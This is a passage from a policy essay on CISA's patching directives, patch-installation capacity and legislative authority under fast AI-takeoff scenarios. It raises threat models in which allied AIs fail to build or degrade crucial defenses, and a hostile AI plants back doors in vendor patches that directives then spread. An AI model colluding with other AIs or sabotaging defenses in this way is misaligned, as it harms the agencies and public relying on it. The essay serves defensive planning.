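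*Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption that defenders would have independent tools. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best AIs are allied with one another, so they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. According to the reply, Buterin's view requires power to be spread among many more actors. Buterin would agree with part of this, since he wrote that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

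The objection has practical consequences for directives. In the SolarWinds case, agencies that installed updates promptly got the back door sooner. If a hostile AI helped write a vendor's patches, an order to install them within three days would spread its code through the government in that time, and CISA's scans would show the original flaw as fixed.

The directive itself poses a similar danger. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses. An attacker who could forge a CISA directive, or alter the catalog, might get a hundred agencies to disconnect the wrong equipment on the same afternoon. Agencies should at least have a way to confirm an unusual directive by telephone. CISA staff already call agencies within a day of issuing a directive.

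### AI that writes patches, and the patches it creates

AI can help defenders by writing patches, but writing is only part of the delay. Suppose a vendor takes 5 days to write a patch and an agency takes 15 to test it, schedule the restart and install it. If AI writes the patch four times as fast, the total drops from 20 days to a little over 16. Yudkowsky made the same point about vaccines, which designers can produce in a day but regulators take far longer to approve.

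A fourfold gain is also a generous assumption. The AI Futures Project cites a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which found that AI made programmers 4 to 20 percent faster. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The Anthropic survey gave a fourfold gain, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is about twofold. These estimates all concern programmers in general. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models beat people at many optimization problems in AI research but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Tracing an obscure flaw in old software may be closer to debugging.

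AI also finds more flaws to patch. Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring of CISA wrote in June that AI was "vastly increasing the pace at which new vulnerabilities are discovered", as CyberScoop reported. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, the software becomes safer in the long run. In the short run, the agency has another patch to install, and attackers can use the published patch to locate the flaw.

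Whether agencies can absorb the extra work depends on how close they are to their limit. Suppose an agency can install 100 patches a week and receives 90. If AI raises the number of new patches by half, to 135, its backlog grows by 35 a week and reaches 455 after three months. An agency that received only 60 a week would go up to 90 and still keep up. The same increase in flaws could therefore leave well-staffed agencies safer and overstretched ones worse off.

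BOD 26-04 eases the load on the overstretched agency by letting it defer fixes for the least dangerous flaws. If 60 percent of its 135 new patches each week could wait for the next upgrade, it would have to install 54. But the 60 percent figure comes from only one agency, and if AI made more flaws automatically exploitable, some of them would move into tiers with shorter deadlines.

Increasing agencies' capacity to install patches would help more than writing patches faster. AI could do some of the installation work, such as matching a new flaw to an agency's inventory, running tests on a copy of a system and drafting the request for downtime. In the 20-day example, halving the agency's 15 days saves 7.5 days, twice the time saved if the vendor writes patches four times as fast. There are no public figures on how many agencies use AI this way. Doing so would require giving an AI system broad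 access to the machines it is supposed to protect, and an attacker who compromised the system would gain that access.

### What wider authority would need

Directives bind only a small share of systems, which limits every estimate, and only Congress can change that share. On the day CISA issued BOD 26-04, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have CISA lead updates to the risk plans for 16 infrastructure sectors, Federal News Network reported. Some of the plans are a decade old. The updates would be due nine months after the bill became law and every two years after that. The first updates would come in time for a two-year takeoff but far too late for a three-month one, and the plans don't require companies such as water utilities to patch anything.

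An enforceable order to private operators would need a penalty. Agencies face pressure from OMB and embarrassment in front of their peers, but neither works on a private utility. One alternative is FedRAMP's approach, under which cloud providers that ignore its new vulnerability rules will lose their certification. But that works only on companies that want federal business. For the rest, Congress would have to choose among fines, conditions on licenses and paying for the work. Payment may be the quickest for small operators, because fines wouldn't fund the equipment they need, such as new firewalls.

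CISA would also have to change how it validates compliance, because its telephone calls and escalations would not scale to tens of thousands of companies. Outside scans like Bitsight's could cover that many, but they miss most of the vulnerabilities in the catalog. To check work inside private networks, CISA would have to rely on companies' own reports, and the Cisco firewall episode showed how wrong honest reports can be.

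Standing plans would be the cheapest of these changes, and CISA could start on them under its existing authority over federal agencies. It could keep draft emergency directives ready for the most widely used gateways, firewalls and login services. Each agency could record where it runs those products, what would replace them and who has authority to switch them off at night, then rehearse the changeover once a year. Rehearsals would probably speed up compliance more than a tighter deadline would, because they would reveal missing inventory entries in time to correct them.

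The plans would also need a trigger. World output would be a poor trigger, since Yudkowsky may be right that it would stay on trend until the end. AI companies' internal data would give earlier notice. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish, including how they split research spending between people and computing power, and the share of technical advances that come from AI. A government that received these figures regularly could watch whether the 9 percent was approaching the 15 percent.

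A trigger based on such estimates would sometimes go off by mistake, so the response should cause little enough disruption that officials are willing to act on a doubtful signal. Canceling leave for patching staff, freezing nonessential software changes and checking backups would be suitable, but disconnecting every remote-access gateway would be too disruptive.
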